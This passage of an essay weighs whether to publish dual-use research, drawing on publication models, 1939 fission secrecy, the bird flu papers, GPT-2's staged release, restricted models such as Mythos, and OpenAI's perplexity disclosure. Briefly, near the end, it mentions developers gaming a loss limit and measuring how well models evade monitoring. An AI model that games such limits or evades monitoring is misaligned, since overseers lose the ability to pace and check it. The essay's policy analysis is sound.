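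The critics' arguments are good when the threat is a flaw in a program. The program's maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Finding a flaw is also easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well find the flaw themselves.

AI misuse more often takes advantage of how people live. In 2019 criminals used software to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. A public warning might protect some people, but it would also make them doubt genuine calls.

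Automatic detection is only a partial answer. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. Researchers built Grover, a program that wrote fake news, so that they could study it. When they filtered Grover's articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. The detector became accurate again only after they trained it on many of those articles. Detecting imitated voices might also require a company to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people as fake.

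Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant but unquantified fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They wrote before language models were very good at finding software flaws, a kind of misuse that defenders can counter with patches. Even for this misuse, the comparison with publishing software flaws is imperfect, because generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking that every patch works, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

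### A simple inequality

The comparison between attackers and defenders can be written as a rule. Publish if

D × p > A × h

where D is the number of months by which publication speeds up the defenders, p is the harm they prevent in each of those months, A is the number of months by which it speeds up the attackers, and h is the harm they do in each of those months.

In the invented examples below, harm is measured in millions of dollars. The first result is a flaw in a bank's software, and the second is a cheap way to imitate voices.

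| Result | Defenders' side (D × p) | Attackers' side (A × h) | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 6 × 3 = 18 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Yes |
| Voice imitation | 3 × 1 = 3 | 12 × 2 = 24 | No |
| Voice imitation, if attackers would find it in a month | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | Yes |
| Voice imitation, if defenders would find it in a month too | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | No |

If attackers would soon discover how to imitate voices on their own, secrecy would delay them by only a month, and publishing would do more good than harm. But if defenders would also discover it on their own, they would gain little from publication, and publishing would again do more harm than good. Shevlane and Dafoe think that in AI the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which employ many researchers and may be the most likely to make the discovery themselves.

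The researcher's confidence also matters. Suppose she thinks attackers will find the method either in one month or in twelve, while the defenders' gain stays at 3. Publishing is right only if the attackers' expected gain is less than a month and a half, so she needs more than a vague feeling that the method is bound to get out. She has to be more than 95 percent confident that attackers will find it in one month.

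Researchers sometimes make a different claim, that another laboratory will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow. Their approach is sensible when a researcher only expects somebody to publish eventually. It is less convincing if she knows that a rival's paper will appear next week, because withholding her own will protect nobody unless she can persuade the rival to wait.

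In practice, p and h are usually guesses, and the inequality leaves out the other benefits of publishing. It also treats harm as accumulating month by month, which is reasonable for fraud but not for a weapon that someone needs to use only once.

### A model of withholding open weights

The inequality treats attackers as a single group, although a foreign intelligence agency and a petty fraudster have very different chances of getting a result by other means. Commey's model separates them. In the model, a laboratory already has a dual-use AI system and chooses among four policies:

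- It keeps control of the system and decides who may use it.
- It gives selected defenders early access, then releases the system to everyone.
- It immediately releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- It immediately releases the weights with minimal restrictions.

If the laboratory keeps control, sophisticated adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute, such as stolen weights or a comparable foreign model. Commey assumes that adversaries find one at a constant rate λ_S and defenders at a constant rate λ_D, which makes the average wait 1/λ. In the main illustration, the rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

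The main condition is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. The reason is easiest to see from the capability that release adds for a group by time t, compared with withholding:

q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the system is to that group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. If q is 1 for both groups, release adds about 0.39 for the adversaries after one year and 0.50 for the defenders. Commey also gives an example in which the defenders would find a substitute much faster, at a rate of 1.5 compared with 0.2 for the adversaries. Release then adds 0.82 for the adversaries and only 0.22 for the defenders.

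Release can still be the worse policy when adversaries are faster than defenders. It gives opportunistic misusers, who wouldn't bother to find a substitute, almost the full benefit of the system, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If these drawbacks are serious enough, keeping control of the system is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

Early access helps only if defenders finish their protections before adversaries find a substitute for the withheld result. Suppose that, on average, defenders need two years and adversaries need three months. A one-year window would then let defenders finish first about 11 percent of the time, and a longer window would barely raise that figure.

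With the main set of numbers, the best policy was to give defenders early access for 1.72 years. Releasing the weights with safeguards came a close second, keeping control came third and minimal restrictions came last. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, control in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. Control was best in only 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2 percent of those with the most.

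These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions tested, not probabilities. Commey chose the numbers for illustration, and the results depend heavily on the ranges. Control was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones, where it was almost level with release with safeguards. The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, although a single leak could supply both. It takes the severity of a catastrophe as given, though people often disagree about that most.

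So the model doesn't establish that a laboratory should release its weights. It does show that the argument that withholding gains time is incomplete until someone has estimated how much time each group gains.

### When any one of several groups can publish

A laboratory may weigh the harms and benefits correctly, decide to keep a result private and then see another laboratory publish it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations in which several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects them all. They show that if each agent acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

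Suppose ten groups have the same result, which is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65 percent, even though each group is right nine times out of ten.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, the "winner's curse". The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the group that publishes is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. A group that wants to publish a result has good reason to recheck its reasoning if it knows that nine others have held the same result back.

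The 65 percent figure depends on the groups making independent mistakes, but real laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, they would all be wrong together, and the chance that at least one publishes would be only 10 percent. An intermediate case is more realistic. If there is a 5 percent chance of a mistake that misleads every group, and the groups otherwise err independently, with each still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, the chance that at least one publishes is about 45 percent.

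Consultation is also less useful when groups tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten groups wrongly favours publishing one time in ten, and they agree to publish only when at least six are in favour. If their mistakes are independent, they will wrongly publish about once in 7,000 cases. If they all make the same mistakes, they will wrongly publish one time in ten, as often as a single group deciding alone. They would do better to consult someone with different training and interests.

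Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. According to an article on the EA Forum, groups can follow it by setting up a joint decision procedure, discussing the matter before anyone acts, or deferring to what the others think. The danger is that the majority will silence someone who is right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, according to the critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Conformity is easier to defend for publication than for most other actions, because a group can postpone publication but can't undo it.

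### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that Hahn and Strassmann had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, it would start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, wanted physicists to keep such results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at about 10 percent. Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent wasn't remote if it meant they might die of it.

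Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, describes what happened next. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that he might later cable to ask him not to publish. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing but had asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

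Szilard still thought it worth concealing how many neutrons each fission released, which determined whether a chain reaction was possible. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help.

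Joliot refused a week later. He believed in open science, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual agreement. If rivals published first, his team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French also did not think that anyone could keep manuscripts circulating in four countries from reaching Germany. Finally, an American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already published the French discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*.

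Joliot told Szilard later in April that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would have to include every laboratory able to do the work. His condition was reasonable, and it shows how hard the curse is to escape, because each laboratory that keeps publishing until the others agree to stop gives them a reason to keep publishing too.

A mistake about independent discovery also helped end the secrecy at Columbia. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois about the experiments, and the physicist had promised to keep quiet. Rabi, unaware of this, learned that the physicist knew and concluded that the secret was out. George Pegram, the head of the physics department, relied on Rabi's report when he decided that Columbia should publish.

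On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart credits its publication with prompting officially supported research on both sides of the coming war, in Britain and Germany, and perhaps also in the Soviet Union.

American physicists began to censor themselves in 1940. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Then, in June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process he had described. They hadn't noticed that their work had anything to do with fission, so they hadn't considered the danger. After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. He offered to have withheld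 papers eventually published with their original dates.

### The withheld graphite measurement

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time, and the figure stayed secret.

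Weart suggests that keeping Fermi's figure for graphite secret may have affected the course of the Second World War. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite in January 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. If they had read Fermi's figure, they might have realised that Bothe was wrong.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives strong reasons to doubt this. Both sides used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons. After correcting for it, Park and colleagues put the absorption of Bothe's graphite at 7.7 millibarns, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to absorb a neutron. The best American graphite of 1942 measured 4.1. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe's graphite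 was only just below that limit, so it really was impractical, even though his figure of 9.2 was too high.

Boron, an impurity that strongly absorbs neutrons, caused most of the difference. The Germans discovered this on their own within months, when Wilhelm Hanle detected boron in the same kind of graphite. The German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. American physicists happened to find an unusually pure raw material from a Pennsylvania oil company. Germany was short of even ordinary coke, which it needed for steel.

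The Germans would therefore have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon works, but they still wouldn't have had any. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, they lacked the capacity to apply the knowledge. Secrecy may also have hurt the defenders, since British scientists continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice. But nobody at Columbia in 1940 could have known how impure German graphite was, and withholding the figure was a sensible precaution even if it turned out to make little difference.

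### Whether to publish interpretability research

In 2023, AI safety researchers debated on an internet forum whether to publish their interpretability research. Most worried less about criminals than about companies that might use the findings to build more powerful models before anyone knew how to control them. The inequality still applies if one side is the number of months safety research gains and the other is the number capability research gains.

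Some participants wanted to publish nearly everything. They pointed out that very few people worked on interpretability, and that publishing would attract academics who might otherwise work on capabilities. Secrecy would also slow the improvement of software tools, which get better when thousands of people use them and complain about them. One participant preferred a future in which capabilities were six months further ahead five years from now, but everyone had good tools for looking inside their models, to one with neither the speed-up nor the tools.

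Others wanted to decide case by case. They would publish work that was unlikely to improve capabilities and show riskier work to a few trusted people first.

Another proposal was a network of researchers who would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Most supporters didn't think existing interpretability research was dangerous, but they wanted arrangements for secrecy in place before the research succeeded, because it might improve capabilities before it made AI safe. No such network existed, though, and independent researchers might have trouble joining one. Joliot's objection would also apply, since members' promises don't bind an outsider who makes the same discovery.

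A later forum post went further and called for researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. It argued that building a safe superintelligence is much harder than building any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are attempting the easier task. A shared idea will therefore usually help them more than it helps those trying to build a safe one. On this view, researchers shouldn't share even minor or already public ideas, because drawing attention to them still helps a little.

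In reply, several critics disputed the premise that useful ideas are easy to give away. They said that most published ideas for improving AI don't work, and that companies lack evidence about which ones do. An unknown researcher with a clever suggestion will find it hard to interest a busy laboratory. Someone too frightened to test an idea may also keep overestimating its importance. Another critic thought that people can't do their best thinking in secrecy, and that researchers who divide colleagues into trusted and untrusted tend to do so in ways that favour themselves.

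Whether publishing a paper does more harm than good depends on how much time it saves capability and safety researchers. Capability researchers outnumber safety researchers, and people cite this in support of both extremes, but it doesn't by itself justify either. Judging by H3 and Hyena, capability research has so far gained something from interpretability, but not much. That favours publishing most of this work for now and deciding case by case about the rest. One interpretability researcher suggested asking whether a result would directly help someone improve a model without helping anyone understand it.

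The same researcher thought the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish, since work that would do harm if published was probably not the best work to do. Another participant agreed that it is often better not to start such a project, because other people may misuse or copy the work even if its authors meant to keep it private.

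## What is published, what is held back and who gets access

A laboratory that considers a result too dangerous to publish in full can publish part of it. Urbina and Ekins published a warning about drug-discovery software without the list of molecules the software had generated, and Alpöge published a proof without the model he used in finding it. Most AI projects have six parts that their owners can release separately.

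| Part | What withholding it can prevent | What withholding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Rivals and criminals learn that something is possible | Nobody outside can check the claim or prepare for the danger |
| Method | Skilled people repeat the work | Other scientists can't repeat it either, so errors survive |
| Code | Less skilled people repeat the work quickly | Researchers waste time rebuilding it, and may build it differently |
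| Data | Others train similar models | Nobody can look for mistakes in the data or use it for other research |
| Weights | People run the model without its safeguards | Outsiders can't study its inner workings or adapt it |
| Access | People the developer hasn't approved use the model at all | Outsiders can't even test how it behaves |

Releasing the weights or giving easy access to a model adds the most potential misusers, because even a fraudster with no technical training can use a finished system. But withholding one part of the work protects nobody if people can rebuild it from the other parts. For example, someone with the method, the data and enough money can retrain the model and get their own weights.

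Developers can also choose when to release something and to whom. In a *staged release*, they publish a result or model in steps, pausing between steps to observe the effects. With *structured access*, they let chosen users work with a model or dataset under conditions, without giving them a copy. They can end this access if something goes wrong.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists tried to publish a finding without its method several years before AI companies did. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to estimate how flu will behave in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic, and which changes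 health officials should look for in wild viruses.

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The United States government, which had helped pay for the research, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both. In December 2011 it announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would find a way to give those details to people who needed them to protect public health. The board could only advise, and the editors of *Science* said their response would depend heavily on the plan for sharing what they left out.

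Nobody produced a workable plan for restricting access to the details. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that it would take too long to settle who should hold them, who should receive them and on what terms, and recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. Laboratories all over the world watch for new strains of flu, so the details would have had to go to many people and probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long.

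At the end of March the board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its advice. It supported publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm, and that the details could help officials recognise a dangerous strain. Fouchier had also explained that his virus was less deadly than early reports had suggested, since ferrets that caught it through the air did not die of it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

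This story doesn't show that the original advice was wrong in principle, though people sometimes tell it as a victory for openness. The papers had changed, the estimate of the danger had fallen, and a third of the board still wanted to withhold part of Fouchier's. Redaction failed largely because it depended on a structured access system that did not exist. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September 2011, so only the method was left to protect by the time the board met. The AI researchers who wanted secrecy arrangements in place before interpretability succeeded were trying to avoid the same position.

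### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. In February it published a paper describing the method and results, together with the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It held back the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. During those months, researchers at several universities studied how people might misuse the model.

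OpenAI reported in November that people surveyed by Cornell University researchers had rated the credibility of the largest version's writing at 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest's at 6.72. Releasing the largest version therefore seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already available.

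It had also built a detector that was about 95 percent accurate on text from the largest version, and warned that this was not accurate enough for the detector to be used alone. This is because most writing is genuine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It will flag 95 of the machine-written articles but also 495 of the human-written ones, so about five out of every six alarms will be false.

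By then OpenAI could no longer control access to the largest version. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put online a version of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. They had rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description. OpenAI had withheld the weights, but the method it published was enough for them to train their own model.

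The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that the caution was unnecessary. Propagandists don't announce which software they use, and they had little reason to want GPT-2, which often drifted off topic after a few paragraphs. The delay let researchers measure the credibility of its text and build detectors before the full model was available, when this work was more useful than it would have been afterwards. In 2020 OpenAI offered the far more capable GPT-3 only through its own computers. This arrangement, called structured access, let the company watch for abuse, cut off customers and charge for the service.

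### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-Rosalind

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it let Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organisations that maintain important software use the model to find and repair flaws, but it did not offer the model to the public. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted the flaws repaired first. This argument for limiting access is stronger for software flaws, which a patch can remove, than it would be for imitated voices.

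Some critics doubted that Mythos Preview was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed. The security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could spot several of the flaws Anthropic had described when given the relevant pieces of code. But this is a much easier task than searching a whole operating system. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in three of ten attempts. This test is better evidence than Anthropic's announcement or its critics' doubts, and it was possible only because Anthropic gave the Institute access to the model.

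Structured access is also only as secure as the least careful organisation that has it. Later in April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that people without permission had accessed Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. A stolen password is less serious than stolen weights, because the company can cancel the password.

The restriction did not last long. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Two successors, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November, but the company continued to keep some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse. Tech Trenches is sceptical of such restraint and complains that when Anthropic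 later postponed a training run, the company's own documents were the only evidence for both the old date and the new one. That complaint only partly applies to Mythos, because dozens of outside organisations knew in April that the model existed and that the public couldn't use it. However, nobody outside Anthropic can verify how much of its lead the company gave up.

In the same month, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, and offered it only to organisations that it had approved. Like Urbina and Ekins's program, the model might also help someone design a poison, so OpenAI wanted to know who would be using it. Restricting access by type of user deprives fewer people here than it would with a general chatbot, because most people have no use for a model that specialises in protein chemistry. It does disadvantage qualified scientists at small institutions or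 in countries that the company doesn't serve, who may find it hard to prove that they are qualified. Unlike the staged release of GPT-2, this kind of vetting has no natural end, because giving defenders a few months with the model won't remove the risk that someone will use it to cause harm.

CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about a *TIME* article, treats the two models as part of a broader trend and mentions the question of who should govern access. Each model's developer chose the users itself.

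### Limiting access to pathogen data

Restricting a finished model comes too late if anyone can train another one on the same data. In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* that governments and scientists should limit access to a narrow band of data about pathogens and leave most biological data open. Controls would come in tiers, with the strictest for the data most likely to give an AI model dangerous abilities, such as measurements that connect changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. Approved scientists could analyse the restricted data in secure computing systems but could not take a copy away.

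The proposal is modelled on biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with Ebola than with yeast. It also builds on an approach developers have already tried. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA from across the living world, but its team left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As expected, the model performed poorly on them.

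That precaution is limited because the excluded genomes are public, and anyone who has the model's weights can train it further on them. Leaving data out therefore protects against misuse only as long as the data are hard to get, which is an argument for controlling the data themselves. Such controls can do little about data that have already been widely copied. They are most useful for experiments that nobody has done yet, particularly large ones designed to produce training data for AI.

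The main burden falls on the scientists who design vaccines and watch for outbreaks, because they want the same measurements. Waiting three months for an application would be a nuisance in an ordinary year and could lead to deaths during an epidemic. The bird flu case suggests that the secure system and its rules have to be working before anyone restricts the data. Keeping the restricted band of data narrow also matters. If officials keep adding datasets for fear of being responsible for leaving out a dangerous one, the proposal will lose the advantage its supporters claim for it.

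### Searching preprints for dangerous content

How much sensitive biology is already public is partly an empirical matter. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for it on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before journals have reviewed them. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 and proceeded in two steps:

1. A program searched for words from official American and international lists, such as the names of dangerous pathogens and techniques. It kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 percent.
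2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, read the 1,000 most recent of these and scored each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine came from definitions of dual-use research of concern, three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and the researchers devised five of their own about matters such as technical detail.

The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. It flagged the 232 papers (23.2 percent) that averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria. Only 13 papers reached that level in all three groups of criteria.

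The 23.2 percent figure covers only papers that had already matched a list of alarming words. If the same rate held for all 2,361 of these papers, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1 percent of the original collection. This is a loose estimate, because the 1,000 papers were not a random sample and the word search would miss dangerous papers that used different words.

A flag also doesn't mean that a paper is dangerous. Sharma and colleagues did not read the methods sections, where most of the usable detail would be, and they had no large set of human judgements to compare with the model's. They checked that the model gave very low scores to 500 biology papers that the word search had rejected and to 500 papers from a server mostly for other sciences. This shows that GPT-4.1 can tell virology from mathematics, but not that it can tell a risky virology paper from a safe one.

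There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The number of flags depends heavily on which model scores the papers. A second language model gave the screened papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. For nine of the 17 criteria, GPT-4.1's repeated scores agreed too little to meet the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The researchers also label some criteria inconsistently. The fourth, for example, is "altered host range" in one place and "enhanced transmissibility" in another.

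So the study is more useful as a trial of a screening tool than as a measurement of risk. Preprint servers' staff have little time, so a quick first reading could help them if a specialist then checked the few papers it flagged before they went online. Screening after publication is much less useful, and a published list of the most worrying papers would itself be an information hazard. Sharma and colleagues recommend open summaries of each paper's contribution, with controlled access to the riskiest methods. This is close to what the biosecurity board first wanted for bird flu, and it would need the same system for deciding who may see the rest, which is still missing.

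### OpenAI's perplexity figures

AI companies also hold back their internal measurements of how good their models are. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that frontier laboratories usually treat these as closely guarded trade secrets. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a series of these measurements, going back to GPT-3.5, in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence" on 22 November 2026.

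The measure is log-perplexity, the same loss that the scaling-laws paper studied in 2020. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token. For every token that actually comes next, take the probability p that the model gave it and average the results:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

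If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the score is their average, 1.04. A lower score is better. OpenAI calculated the score on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The middle column below shows each score converted back into a probability, which is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

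| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train a model beyond a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS, a business news site, points out that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

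He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He kept back nearly everything a competitor would want to copy. The post gives no figures for computation, model size or training data mixture, and it doesn't describe the methods that lowered the loss. The test code also stayed private, which stops developers from training on it but prevents most outsiders from checking the scores.

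### What outsiders learned from the curve

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Governments and the public had no comparable view of this change before OpenAI published its figures.

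The cause of the acceleration matters a great deal for safety, because if AI systems are improving their successors, the acceleration may continue to reinforce itself. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed to the design of its most recent models.

gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, thought that public information already explained most of the jump. *gw's Shortform* recalled that OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Outsiders could then estimate that five or six months passed between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra. On this account, the steep part of the curve shows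 OpenAI catching up in a single burst.

The inference may be wrong, and gw offers it only as the leading explanation. But it illustrates what a competitor can infer from a few scores and an executive's remarks. They suggest when OpenAI solved a problem and how long the next training run took, but not how OpenAI solved the problem.

Others questioned whether the curve measured what it seemed to. In Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out. He also notes that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though people who used both models would not call them nearly equal. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come after pretraining, chiefly from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving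 problems and which this measure doesn't capture. Pachocki had acknowledged this omission. He had also warned that improvements will look smaller as models approach the lowest possible score (L∞ in the scaling-law equation), which nobody knows.

### Other companies' replies

According to thezvi, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, responded by announcing that the company's MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's private test, which OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use. That put it close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is fair because the two companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way, which is uncommon for models from different companies.

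Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another divides it into 200 longer tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.00. The total for the whole file is 200 in both cases, even though the second model seems worse. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which would give both models a score of about 0.29. Companies would still need a shared test that none of them had trained on.

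Anthropic took longer. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi, urged it to publish, arguing that OpenAI's decision proved the numbers couldn't be very commercially sensitive. But that decision proved only that OpenAI was willing to accept the consequences of publishing, which might be worse for a company in a different position. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December because of legal restrictions after its stock market listing.

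On 4 December, Anthropic released its own loss curve "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling-laws study. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 noticed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Joliot refused to keep fission results secret unless every laboratory did the same, but in this case one company's disclosure was enough to prompt two others to follow within two weeks.

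Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures:

- It misses reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a worse capability score, 137 compared with 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
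- Developers could make the number worse without making the model weaker, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models aims their developers didn't intend.

He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, likewise think a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways to slow development. They point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would be a poor measure of what it could do.

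These objections apply to using perplexity as a limit. They do little to weaken the case for publishing it, because a measure can be informative without being the only basis for a decision. But if the figures came to determine what a company was allowed to train, gaming would become a greater problem for publication too.

### Showing capability without showing how to build it

The 2020 scaling-laws paper and the 2026 post both report loss. A developer could use the paper's curves to plan a training run. The post relates loss only to dates, so a competitor can learn from it how far ahead OpenAI is, but not how to catch up.

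Raschka praised the post as "great and rare transparency" but wanted the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Outsiders could then judge much better whether OpenAI was using more computation or had found better methods. Competitors could also see how much improvement a given amount of computation produces, and so how much they could gain by looking for those methods. Publishing more detail about what a model can do can therefore gradually reveal how to build it.

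Anthropic has disclosed a little about the computation used to train its models. Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's collaborator in 2020 and now Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less, 机器之心 reports. The figure is useful to lawmakers because California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26 operations in its definition of a frontier model. It is also encouraging to companies that thought they couldn't afford to compete.

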